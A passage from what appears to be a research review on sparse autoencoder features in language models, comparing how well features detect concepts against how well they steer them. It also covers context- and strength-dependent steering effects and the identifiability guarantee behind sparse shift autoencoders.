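Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AxBench*, 2025) had already found a gap between detection and control, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. They measured detection by AUC. To measure control, they steered the models and had another language model give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any of them is low.

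| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small number of added weights, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction to both detect and steer. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The fact that a direction detects a concept is therefore poor evidence that it also controls that concept.

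Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the larger model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times the score without the filter. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores in *AxBench*. Their filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature fails the filter, while the averages for rival methods include all concepts. Some SAE features therefore steer well, but a user may want to steer towards a concept that has no such feature.

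In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference. Features that detected a topic well often steered towards it too, which weakens the case for a strict division between features that detect and features that control. The test covered at most the 50 best matches per site, so it provides little evidence about the average feature.

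*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering. Features with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so when completeness is low and a concept is split across several features, including more of those features could also help.

None of these studies of selection measured whether unrelated concepts stayed the same. Mueller and colleagues measured this in a second version of their experiment, which chose features by their estimated effect on the output. The effects of steering became much larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower.

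### Effects that depend on context and strength

An average effect can also hide large differences between inputs. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. In all three types of SAE they tested, few features changed the scores in the same direction every time, as a feature with one fixed effect would.

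Features for stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, although these usually covered several directions. Features involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt had mostly scattered effects. This is expected for copying, because the word the feature helps produce differs between prompts. Such a feature can be understandable and important to the model without being useful for steering.

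The effect of steering also depends on its strength. One of the Qwen features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the feature was strongly amplified, none did. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative, philosophical voice, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A researcher who tests a label at only one strength could easily miss this change in voice.

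Some of these problems can be predicted before any steering. Duan measured 300 features in each of four language models, recording how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how many later features it disturbed. Statistics such as how close an atom is to its neighbours predicted both properties better than how often or how strongly the feature was active. Choosing features that were predicted to do well improved both properties in GPT-2, but it improved only consistency in Pythia-70M and only reduced the number of disturbed features in Llama-3.1-8B. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so each new model needs its own steering measurements before the predictions can be trusted.

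### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE with a guarantee that each direction changes one concept. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between the activations of two texts. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each have five concepts, but only three differ, and nobody has to label which ones.

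If activations are linear in the concepts, the difference between two activations is

δh = A δc,

where δc lists the changes in the concepts that can vary within a pair, and the columns of A are their directions. The SSAE learns a linear encoder and decoder that rebuild δh from a code with few nonzero entries. The guarantee has four main conditions:

- The activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than dimensions.
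- The pairs are varied enough. In particular, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Under these conditions, the best solution recovers the columns of A, apart from their order and scale. With perfect reconstruction, the code must be a linear function of the true changes, and combining several changes in one code entry would make the code less sparse on average. Adding one of the decoder's directions to an activation then changes exactly one concept.

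In the running example, the SSAE could not separate all three concepts if they all varied within pairs, because three directions in a plane are never linearly independent. It could separate striped and red if round stayed fixed within each pair, but only if the concepts varied in strength instead of being on or off.

The table shows MCCs on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs.

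| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE did best on the simple word pairs, where the conditions are easiest to meet. On the more realistic data, its lead over the ordinary SAE was smaller, and the probes, which had labels, did considerably better. The SSAE's steering directions also carried over to new words. Its direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked better on words for household objects than the directions from ordinary SAEs.

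The guarantee does not fully cover the method as used, because training replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, and the code has more entries than there are varying concepts. Making the code larger lowered the MCC substantially but made steering more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better identification improves steering.

In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, SSAEs had an average selectivity of only 0.29 to 0.50, although the best single feature reached 1.29. If all the theorem's conditions had held and training had found the best solution, steering should have changed one concept at a time. The theorem requires changes in the concepts to vary continuously, which they may not do here because the grammar's concepts are categories. The strong steering may also have lowered selectivity. The theorem assumes that activations are linear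 in the concepts at any strength, but the experiment steered at five times a feature's normal maximum, well outside the range in which anyone has checked this.
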